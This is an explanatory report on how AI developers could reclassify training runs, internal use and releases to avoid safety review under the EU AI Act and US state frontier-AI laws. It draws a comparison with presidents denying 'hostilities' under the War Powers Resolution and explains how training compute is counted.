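# Reclassifying AI training runs and releases to avoid safety review

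## What triggers a safety review of an AI model

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence do not cover most models. They apply only to defined categories of training runs, models and releases, such as models trained with more than a set amount of computing power or models offered to people outside the developer. Reclassification means describing a training run, model or release so that it falls into a category with lighter review duties, or none, when another category arguably fits. The term applies whatever the developer's motive. Safety review means any notification, testing, risk assessment, publication or approval that a statute or a company's own policy requires. A trigger is a fact that makes one of these requirements apply.

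### From training run to release

A large language model begins with pre-training, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training follows, usually fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. A developer can also make a smaller "student" model by training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation.

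Staff then test the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or hacking. By then, the developer's own employees are often already using it to write code or do research, which is called internal deployment. The developer may next release the model to partners or selected customers. The general release that follows usually comes with a system card or model card, in which the developer reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Many later updates involve further training. The stages overlap a good deal, and a company can use a model internally, give a few customers access and continue training it in the same week.

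A developer can come under a duty at any of these points, even before the model exists. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who has started to train a large enough model. The computing power that a developer intends to use counts as well as what it has already used, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. In the European Union, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the AI Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A developer that plans its training run in advance may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

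Internal use of a model is a trigger for large developers in California. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

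Release is the most familiar trigger, though laws use different terms for it. In California, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, a law firm's copy of that part of the EU AI Act, defines the two events on which most EU duties depend. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use by a customer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. The second definition mentions only systems, so the duties on general-purpose models depend mainly on the first.

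### The rules in force and enacted

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American regulation through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order defined the models it covered in two ways. The first definition described dangerous capabilities in general terms. The second, which was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

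The states then acted on their own. Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, which brought the law close to California's (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment also defined a "large developer" by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent yearly audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

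The three state laws define most of their terms the same way. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer trains frontier models, and a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

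In the EU, the corresponding category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) restate the presumption that a general-purpose model falls into this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's timeline, the duties on such models have applied since 2 August 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

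Companies also have their own rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. These policies were voluntary at first, but California now requires every large frontier developer to have one, and Kodama and Chen note that the commitments in it are now legally binding there.

| Rule | Who it covers | What sets off a duty | What the developer must do | From when |
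|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | Notify within two weeks of meeting the test or knowing that the model will; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
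| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations); extra duties above $500 million revenue | Release of a new or substantially modified model; a critical safety incident; for large developers, also internal use | Publish a transparency report; report incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a framework, summarise risks of internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California; for large developers, also developing or operating a frontier model in the state | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
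| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | As in New York | As in New York. Large developers: also commission a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 (disclosure statement); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Developers that adopt one | A capability level that the developer has defined | The tests and safeguards that the framework ties to that level | Set by each company; compulsory for large developers in California since 1 January 2026 |

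The New York entries follow the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois duties follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three state rows may not be permanent, because President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

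The four statutes rely on filing, publication and testing requirements, and none makes a regulator's approval a condition of releasing a frontier model. The requirements can be light for a smaller company. In California, for example, a firm with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report. That report need only contain items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only companies above the revenue threshold must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

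A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sold in both the EU and the US is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the states' threshold of 10^26, so its provider must notify the Commission but has no obligations under the three state laws for that model. The thresholds also differ in how strictly they apply. Crossing the EU threshold is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other criteria, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The state definitions allow neither exception. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP or less is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

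### Why every definition has an edge

A rule for frontier models must specify which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that otherwise cautious companies will do more than the law requires, while others will break it by accident. Compute is attractive to legislators as a criterion because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, so a company can find out early whether a planned model will be covered.

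The exact position of a compute threshold has little to do with danger. Nobody expects a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations to be markedly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, yet only the first counts as a frontier model in California. Any other threshold would have the same problem, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The paper invokes Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also warns that better algorithms will produce highly capable models below any fixed threshold.

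California's legislators faced this difficulty in 2024 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May of that year covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and added a cost floor of $100 million. As chips get cheaper, more large runs fall below the cost floor and leave the category, whereas the performance test would have brought smaller runs in. A capability test also draws a boundary, but a less clear one, because somebody has to judge what counts as similar performance.

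The wording of the laws, as well as their numerical thresholds, limits what they cover. Under the state laws, a foundation model must have been trained on a "broad data set", so a specialised biology model may fall outside them at any size. The revoked federal order had a separate and much lower threshold for such models. The New York and Illinois acts end their definitions of a "person" with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government agency training its own model is not a frontier developer. A "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, but the statutes do not specify how much modification is substantial and instead require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide.

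Even a starting date can be uncertain. In Illinois, the framework and audit clauses give a date of 1 January 2028, but the clause on transparency reports gives no date. The law as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and the basic report doesn't depend on having a framework, so a reader could fairly expect that report to be required from 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note from before the governor signed, instead puts the reports in 2028 with the audits.

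### Changed activities, favourable readings and false statements

A developer can fall outside a rule by changing what it does. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 9 × 10^25, including all later fine-tuning. If the company has no other large model, it is not a frontier developer under California law and owes no report. Everything it says about the run is true. Its reason for choosing a smaller run makes no difference, because the state definitions of a frontier model have no anti-avoidance rule. Such rules exist in some other areas of law, and they disregard the form of an arrangement when its purpose is to escape a duty.

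A company can choose a favourable reading of the law without changing what it does. For example, it might lend an unreleased model to 300 businesses to find the model's faults, while the businesses also use it for their daily work. If the primary purpose is evaluation, the company has not deployed the model and does not have to publish a transparency report. SB 53 contains no test for which purpose is primary, so the company and a regulator could disagree in good faith. Neither reading is plainly wrong until a court or an agency settles the point.

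A developer could instead misstate the facts, for example by telling the state that a run took 8 × 10^25 operations when it took 1.2 × 10^26. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and they forbid large developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. A false compute figure doesn't obviously fall under either prohibition, though a company that used one to explain why it had assessed no risks would come close. New York also penalises false information in a disclosure statement, but the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for that statement, so the state office would have to ask for compute separately.

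The same prohibitions exempt a statement the developer made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, so whether a misreading is treated as a false statement can depend on what the developer knew at the time.

From outside, the three companies look alike because each has a model and no published report. A run may stop at 9 × 10^25 operations because the money ran out, the model had stopped improving, another project needed the chips, or a lawyer pointed out where the threshold was. Several of these may be true at once. The developer holds the evidence (training logs, planning documents, internal messages) that would distinguish the reasons. Outsiders can seldom see intent, and the absence of a review does not by itself show which kind of conduct led to it.

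## Military action described as something less than hostilities

One of the longest-running arguments over how to categorise an activity, and so which rules apply to it, concerns American military action. Since 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" has had about two months to win Congress's approval or stop. Presidents of both parties have concluded that air strikes, ground combat and the deaths of American soldiers did not amount to hostilities, and have often given their legal reasons in public.

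### The War Powers Resolution

The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) is a binding law, despite its name. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto after years of war in Vietnam. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *The War Powers Resolution*, the drafters wanted both Congress and the president to take part in decisions that might lead to war, while leaving the president room to respond to an attack.

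The president's first duty is to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The House committee that drafted the bill explained in its 1973 report that this meant asking members for their advice while the decision was still open, and that merely informing them was not enough.

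The president must send a written report to the leaders of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours whenever forces enter hostilities or imminent hostilities, enter a foreign country "while equipped for combat", or substantially enlarge a combat force already abroad. He must give his reasons, his legal authority and an estimate of how long the involvement will last.

The 60-day limit applies only to hostilities and imminent hostilities. It runs from the day the president submits the report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier. He must then stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the operation, extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops if he certifies that their safety requires it. Because the operation must end if Congress does nothing, a president who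 lacks the votes has an incentive to describe it as something less than hostilities.

The statute does not define "hostilities". Jacob Javits, its main sponsor in the Senate, agreed at a 1973 hearing that the word was vague and added that the decision "would be for the President to make". The House committee explained in its report that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new word somewhat broader. It wrote that hostilities also covered a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict".

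Presidents can also submit a report without saying whether the action counts as hostilities. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited the clause that starts the 60 days. President Ford sent that one in 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, and the fighting was over by the time he reported. Omitting the clause does not legally prevent the 60 days from starting, because they also run from the date when a report on hostilities was due. But somebody then has to establish that a report was due, and that depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law does not define.

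### Libya in 2011

On 17 March 2011 the United Nations Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. American forces began striking air defences and airfields on 19 March. Two days later Obama (2011) notified both chambers of Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Commencement of Military Operations*. He called the strikes limited in "nature, duration, and scope", and wrote that he was reporting "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", without naming a clause. NATO began taking over the operation on 31 March and had full command by 4 April. The operation continued past 20 May, the sixtieth day after Obama's letter, without authorisation from Congress.

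The White House set out its legal position in *United States Activities in Libya* (2011), released on 15 June, 26 days after the 60-day limit had passed. The legal argument takes up one paragraph of a long report. The White House accepted that American forces were conducting military operations but denied that these were the kind of hostilities that the 60-day rule covers. According to the report, the Pentagon had spent about $716 million by 3 June, including $398 million on munitions. Other countries had flown three-quarters of the more than 10,000 sorties, but the United States supplied nearly 70 percent of the coalition's intelligence capabilities and most of its refuelling aircraft. American forces also still struck air defences and occasionally fired missiles from Predator drones.

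Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the full argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. His testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011), relied on a combination of four factors. The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation with a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Their exposure was limited, with no casualties and no active exchanges of fire. The risk of escalation was limited, largely because there were no ground troops. The military means were limited. Most of the American contribution was intelligence and refuelling, and the munitions dropped since the handover were a tiny fraction of those used in Kosovo in 1999, when American forces delivered over 23,000 weapons in 78 days.

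Koh said the conclusion might have been different if any factor had been missing or present to a different degree. But he set no thresholds, so nobody could use the test to work out in advance how many missile strikes would be too many. His factors also depend heavily on the danger to Americans. Drone strikes are less risky for the attacker than strikes by piloted aircraft, so replacing pilots with drones makes an operation look less like hostilities even if the damage on the ground is the same. Koh denied being indifferent to Libyan lives. He argued that the statute's reference to the "introduction" of American forces into hostilities showed that Congress had mainly been worried about American troops.

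Two other senior lawyers had told the White House that the American role did amount to hostilities, which meant that Obama had to end or scale back the mission after 20 May. They were Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose legal interpretations normally bind the executive branch. The attorney general, Eric Holder, supported Krass. Obama sided instead with Koh and the White House counsel, Robert Bauer. Charlie Savage of the New York Times revealed the lawyers' advice on 17 June, in an article that Truthout republished as *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*.

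As the deadline approached, Johnson proposed stopping the drone strikes and continuing only to support NATO. According to Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*, Savage later said in a talk that Johnson and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel did not regard a mission without missile fire as hostilities. Johnson's proposal would have changed the operation so that it did not count as hostilities, while Koh argued that it already did not, even with the missile strikes.

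Obama also reached the decision in an unusual way. The Office of Legal Counsel normally gathers other agencies' views and then issues an interpretation, which a president can overrule but rarely does. This time the White House collected competing views informally and Obama chose between them. Jack Goldsmith, who had led the office under President George W. Bush, argued in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011) that a president who decides the legal question himself will inevitably lean towards the answer that saves his policy. Koh's role particularly surprised him, because Koh had spent a quarter of a century as the leading academic critic of presidents who go to war alone.

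### An armed conflict without hostilities

After the hearing, Senator Richard Lugar asked Koh in writing whether American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya. Koh (2011) replied in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* that they were, at least "for purposes of international law". This is hard to reconcile with the House committee's 1973 report, because if "hostilities" is the broader term, forces in an armed conflict should also be in hostilities.

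Koh answered that the two terms belonged to different bodies of law and that neither the statute nor the committee's report specifically defined "hostilities". The first point is fair, since similar words often have different legal meanings in different statutes. His use of the committee's report is less convincing. In his testimony he quoted the sentence about the broader term, then said the committee gave no clear direction on what either term meant. But the next sentence of the report, which the Congressional Research Service also quotes, extends "hostilities" to a confrontation without any shooting. A committee report is not law, but a campaign in which American drones were firing missiles falls well within the committee's description.

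Lugar also asked whether the administration would regard people as taking a direct part in hostilities against the United States if they gave the Taliban the kind of help that American forces were giving NATO, such as refuelling and intelligence. Koh replied that this depended heavily on the facts, and that the executive branch had not generally used the concept from international law to interpret the War Powers Resolution.

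Under Koh's reading, Obama was exempt only from the time limit. He had reported to Congress within 48 hours, and by its own count his administration had by then taken part in more than ten hearings and thirty briefings on Libya. Congress knew about the operation, including the drone strikes, but the operation no longer had to end automatically at the deadline if Congress did not authorize it.

### The case for the narrow reading

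The narrow meaning of "hostilities" predates Koh. In 1975 lawyers at the State and Defense Departments told Congress that the term meant a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. The Office of Legal Counsel adopted this definition in 1980 and excluded sporadic attacks. Chesney (2011), in *White House Clarifies Position on Libya and the WPR*, traced the later practice and concluded that it gave Obama's argument a strong foundation, though he thought the argument could still be challenged. The table combines his examples with Koh's.

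| Operation | What happened | The administration's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1982–84 | Repeated attacks on about 1,600 marines killed four and wounded several dozen, before a bomb destroyed their barracks | Not hostilities, even after the bombing |
| Grenada, 1983 | 1,900 troops landed; nearly 20 Americans died | Did not acknowledge that hostilities had begun |
| Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Repeated combat with Iranian forces during a programme to protect oil tankers | The 60-day rule did not apply |
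| Somalia, 1993 | Ground combat killed more than two dozen American soldiers | "Intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal |
| Bosnia, 1995 | A series of air strikes | Separate reports on specific strikes; none started the clock |

Koh argues that if these cases did not count as hostilities, Libya could hardly count either. This argument works only if the earlier administrations were right. Each was judging its own conduct under a law that Congress had passed to restrain the executive branch, so the cases are better evidence that the branch has been consistent than that its reading of the law is correct. Bosnia also shows how an administration can avoid a time limit by treating a campaign as a series of separate incidents.

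Walter Dellinger, who had led the Office of Legal Counsel under President Clinton, called Obama's position "defensible" but criticised how he had reached it. Koh also argued on practical grounds that applying the 60-day rule mechanically could force the United States out of an operation its allies depended on. The White House predicted that other countries would probably withdraw too, leaving civilians unprotected.

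Koh also argued in the administration's defence that Congress had acquiesced. He quoted leaders of both parties, including Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who said that the act had "no application" to Libya. He also quoted John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, who said on 1 June that the administration had legally met the requirements. But on 16 June, after the White House published its reasoning, Boehner said that the denial of hostilities failed the "straight-face test", citing the drone attacks and a cost of $10 million a day. The House had already passed a non-binding resolution criticising Obama for giving no "compelling rationale", as RFE/RL reported. On 24 June the House rejected a resolution authorising the operation and a bill restricting money for it.

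Those votes make it hard to say what the House wanted. Inaction is also weak evidence of consent under a statute that treats it as a refusal. Congress had not always accepted the executive's label. In 1983 it declared by law that the hostilities clause had applied in Lebanon since 29 August of that year, and authorised the marines to stay.

The courts did not settle the matter. Ten members of the House sued over Libya in *Kucinich v. Obama*, but Judge Reggie Walton ruled that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because they had ample legislative means to oppose the operation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *War Powers Suit Dismissed*. A federal appeals court had earlier upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Yugoslavia for lack of standing, in an opinion by Silberman (2000). The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of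 Congress* covers eight such cases and finds that judges have so far left the question to the president and Congress.

### From Korea to Iran

Presidents used milder names for wars before the statute existed. In June 1950 Harry Truman sent forces to Korea under Security Council resolutions without asking Congress for authority. He told reporters that the country was not at war, and agreed when one suggested calling the intervention a "police action". More than 33,000 Americans died in battle over the next three years. No law then set a deadline that depended on what the fighting was called, so the name mattered mainly to the constitutional argument about whether the president needed a declaration of war.

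In September 2025 the Trump administration began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. Trump reported the first strike to Congress, and a few weeks later the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The strikes continued after 60 days. The administration said they were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. As in Libya, the government said there was an armed conflict under international law but no hostilities under American law. But Koh had relied on four factors together, including a Security Council mandate and a supporting role in an alliance, while the Trump administration relied mainly on the safety of American forces.

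American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who faced criminal charges in New York. The administration had not consulted Congress beforehand, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the raid as a law-enforcement operation with military support. Because the raid ended within hours, this description mattered more for consultation than for the 60-day limit.

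The dispute about Iran concerned when hostilities end. The fighting began on 28 February 2026 and Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day clock ran out on 1 May, as CBS News explained in *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. A ceasefire had started on 7 April. According to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that the administration understood the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire. The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

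The ceasefire began 36 days after the notification, so pausing the 60-day clock would have left 24 days if fighting resumed. If hostilities had terminated, any new fighting would start a new 60-day clock. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) described the letter as effectively resetting the clock, and Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported that the administration planned to start the count over.

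The statute sets a deadline in calendar days, with no provision for a pause. After that, the president must end "any use" of the forces he reported on, which covers more than shooting. Trump's letter did not announce a withdrawal, as NOTUS (2026) pointed out, and American forces stayed in the region and maintained a naval blockade. Democrats argued that the blockade itself counted as hostilities. In the same letter, Trump called the threat from Iran "significant", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A blockade during an uneasy truce fits fairly well with the House committee's description of a confrontation without shots.

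The administration also had an argument, because Chesney had reasoned in 2011 that the clock stops applying once forces are no longer in hostilities or close to them, and a lasting ceasefire is the kind of result the deadline is meant to produce. Under the 1975 definition, more than three weeks without an exchange of fire would count strongly in Trump's favour. It was harder to say whether new fighting was imminent, which the statute treats the same as fighting itself. Congress did not press the point, and members left Washington for a week without acting.

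Trump also told reporters that he did not think the law's demand was constitutional. In 2011, by contrast, Koh confirmed that the executive branch still accepted a 1980 opinion that Congress may impose a 60-day limit. The meaning of "hostilities" matters most to presidents who accept the limit, because they have to argue that it does not apply if they want to continue military action without a vote.

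### The German court and the AWACS flights

A German case turned out very differently. In early 2003, shortly before the American invasion of Iraq, NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft to watch the airspace over Turkey, with German soldiers among the crews. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 1994 that the German constitution requires the consent of the Bundestag, the parliament, before the armed forces take part in armed operations. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government regarded the flights as routine alliance surveillance and did not ask for consent. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, took the government to court.

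The court ruled against the government on 7 May 2008, even though the crews had not fired on anyone. The judges asked whether there had been concrete grounds to expect that German soldiers would become involved in fighting. They found that there had, because the aircraft were guarding Turkey against a possible attack from Iraq while a war there was about to begin.

The court reviewed the classification in full, without deferring to the government's assessment. It also held that in doubtful cases judges should interpret the consent requirement in parliament's favour. Under that approach Koh's argument would have been much harder to make, because uncertainty about the word "hostilities" would have counted against the president. A German parliamentary group can also bring this kind of dispute to the constitutional court, while American judges have turned members of Congress away. However, the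 German court refused an emergency order in March 2003 and gave its judgment five years after the flights had ended.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The comparison works best for the parts of AI law that rely on undefined or flexible terms, such as "primary purpose" and "substantially modified" in California's SB 53. A developer could argue about either term much as Koh argued about hostilities. It might defend a trial as evaluation by arguing that it involves few customers, lasts only a month, collects feedback and carries little risk of wider access. Even if all of that were true, nobody could say how many customers would turn the trial into a deployment. A compute threshold leaves less room for such arguments, though developers can still dispute which operations to count.

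Developers also interpret the rules for themselves, at least at first. Goldsmith's criticism of Obama applies to a chief executive who announces a release date and then asks whether the release needs a review. A company's lawyers may have less independence than the Office of Legal Counsel, and Obama rejected even that office's advice on Libya. The public learned of the advice only because officials talked to a reporter.

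Outsiders know less about what AI companies are doing than Congress knew about the military action in Libya. The White House published figures on sorties, costs and munitions, and Congress could see the bombing on the news. Congress and the White House both knew roughly what the forces were doing but disagreed about what to call it. Outsiders may not know that a company has carried out a training run or that its staff are using an unreleased model, so they have less chance to challenge how the company classifies these activities.

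This matters more because the AI statutes rely so heavily on disclosure. Koh's interpretation removed a deadline but did not affect the president's report. A developer that interprets a reporting duty as not applying to it withholds the information others would need to question that interpretation. The developer also escapes less control than a president does, because it never needed anyone's approval.

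The weakness of American courts in war powers disputes only partly carries over to AI. Judges rejected the war powers suits largely because legislators were the plaintiffs. A state attorney general who sues a company under SB 53 is an ordinary plaintiff enforcing an ordinary statute, so a judge would have no special reason to avoid deciding what "deploy" means. The bigger obstacle is likely to be finding out that there are grounds to sue. The AWACS case shows that judges can review a classification even in military matters, but also that they can rule long after the ruling would have made a difference.

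The largest difference is that a private developer has no authority over a safety law comparable to a president's constitutional command of the armed forces. A president can argue that a statute intrudes on that power, or that decades of executive practice have settled the statute's meaning, but a court doesn't have to treat a developer's past conduct as precedent. The comparison is closer when a government trains or uses a model itself, particularly for military purposes, because officials could then make some of the same constitutional arguments.

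Companies also have less to lose by complying than presidents do. If Obama had accepted that Libya involved hostilities, he would have had to win a vote or pull out of a war while allies depended on him. A developer that accepts it has deployed a model in California must publish a transparency report. The report could delay a launch or embarrass the company, but the company usually has less reason to read the law narrowly than a president does in wartime. The war powers cases are also a selection of famous disputes, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies will stretch a definition.

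They do show how an interpretation can expand when no one objects to it. In 1975, government lawyers described hostilities as exchanges of fire. Their successors excluded sporadic attacks from the definition in 1980 and intermittent engagements in 1993, and by 2011 Koh could present the narrow reading as a long tradition. If a regulator lets the first generous reading of "primary purpose" pass without comment, the next developer can cite it as accepted practice.

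## How the computing power of a training run is counted

To determine whether a model is above a compute threshold, a developer must first decide which operations to count. This choice made little difference when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave this estimate in a 2025 article written jointly with a policy newsletter at Google DeepMind, a company with an interest in the rules. Developers have since moved more of their computing to later stages of training, so two developers could count the compute for the same model differently and get totals on opposite sides of a threshold.

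### Estimating the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run, since nobody counts them individually. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission lists the peak speed of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as 989 trillion operations per second. If 20,000 of these chips run at half their peak speed for 94 days, they perform about 8 × 10^25 operations.

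The architecture method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^25 operations.

Both methods depend on assumptions. If the developer in the first example believes that its chips reached 40 percent of peak speed, its estimate drops to 6.4 × 10^25. The Commission accepts any method if the developer documents its assumptions and judges the result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. The state laws don't specify a method or a margin of error.

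Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Spreading a run over several data centres doesn't reduce the count either, because the EU and state thresholds apply to the model, so the developer has to add up the operations from every site.

### What the EU and the states include

The AI Act's threshold refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

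The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. The wording of this exception covers text that a developer generated and published itself, though the reason applies better to text the developer found on the web.

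A provider can also leave out of the count safety tests, research that only informs its staff, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Excluding safety tests is easy to defend, because a company that had to count them would have a reason to do fewer. The case for excluding reward models is weaker, because they take a lot of computing and directly affect what a model learns, as Epoch AI notes.

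The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" suggests that training after release doesn't count. The Commission, however, treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run, including work after release, as development of the same model, and expects the provider to keep monitoring the total. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 and later adds 2 × 10^24. On the Commission's view, the provider must notify, but it could cite the recital to argue that the later training doesn't count. The guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

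The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the total computing power to include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words.

Neither statute mentions synthetic data. A regulator could argue that "include" introduces a list of examples and that generating training data is part of training a model. A developer could reply that the legislators listed stages of training and left out data generation, even though the EU had named it a year earlier. New York can resolve this by regulation. As Cooley points out, the state's new AI office has broad power to make rules, a power California's law doesn't give its own agency.

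| Use of compute | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible training data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
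| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Generating synthetic data can use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25 percent of the pre-training compute budget of phi-4, though that model is known for its unusually heavy use of such data. Developers also use models to filter data, break maths problems into steps and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. It is hard to say which of these activities generate data and which only prepare it.

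### A model with three possible totals

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. If all three count, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If only pre-training counts, the total is 8 × 10^25, and the model is not a frontier model under the state laws.

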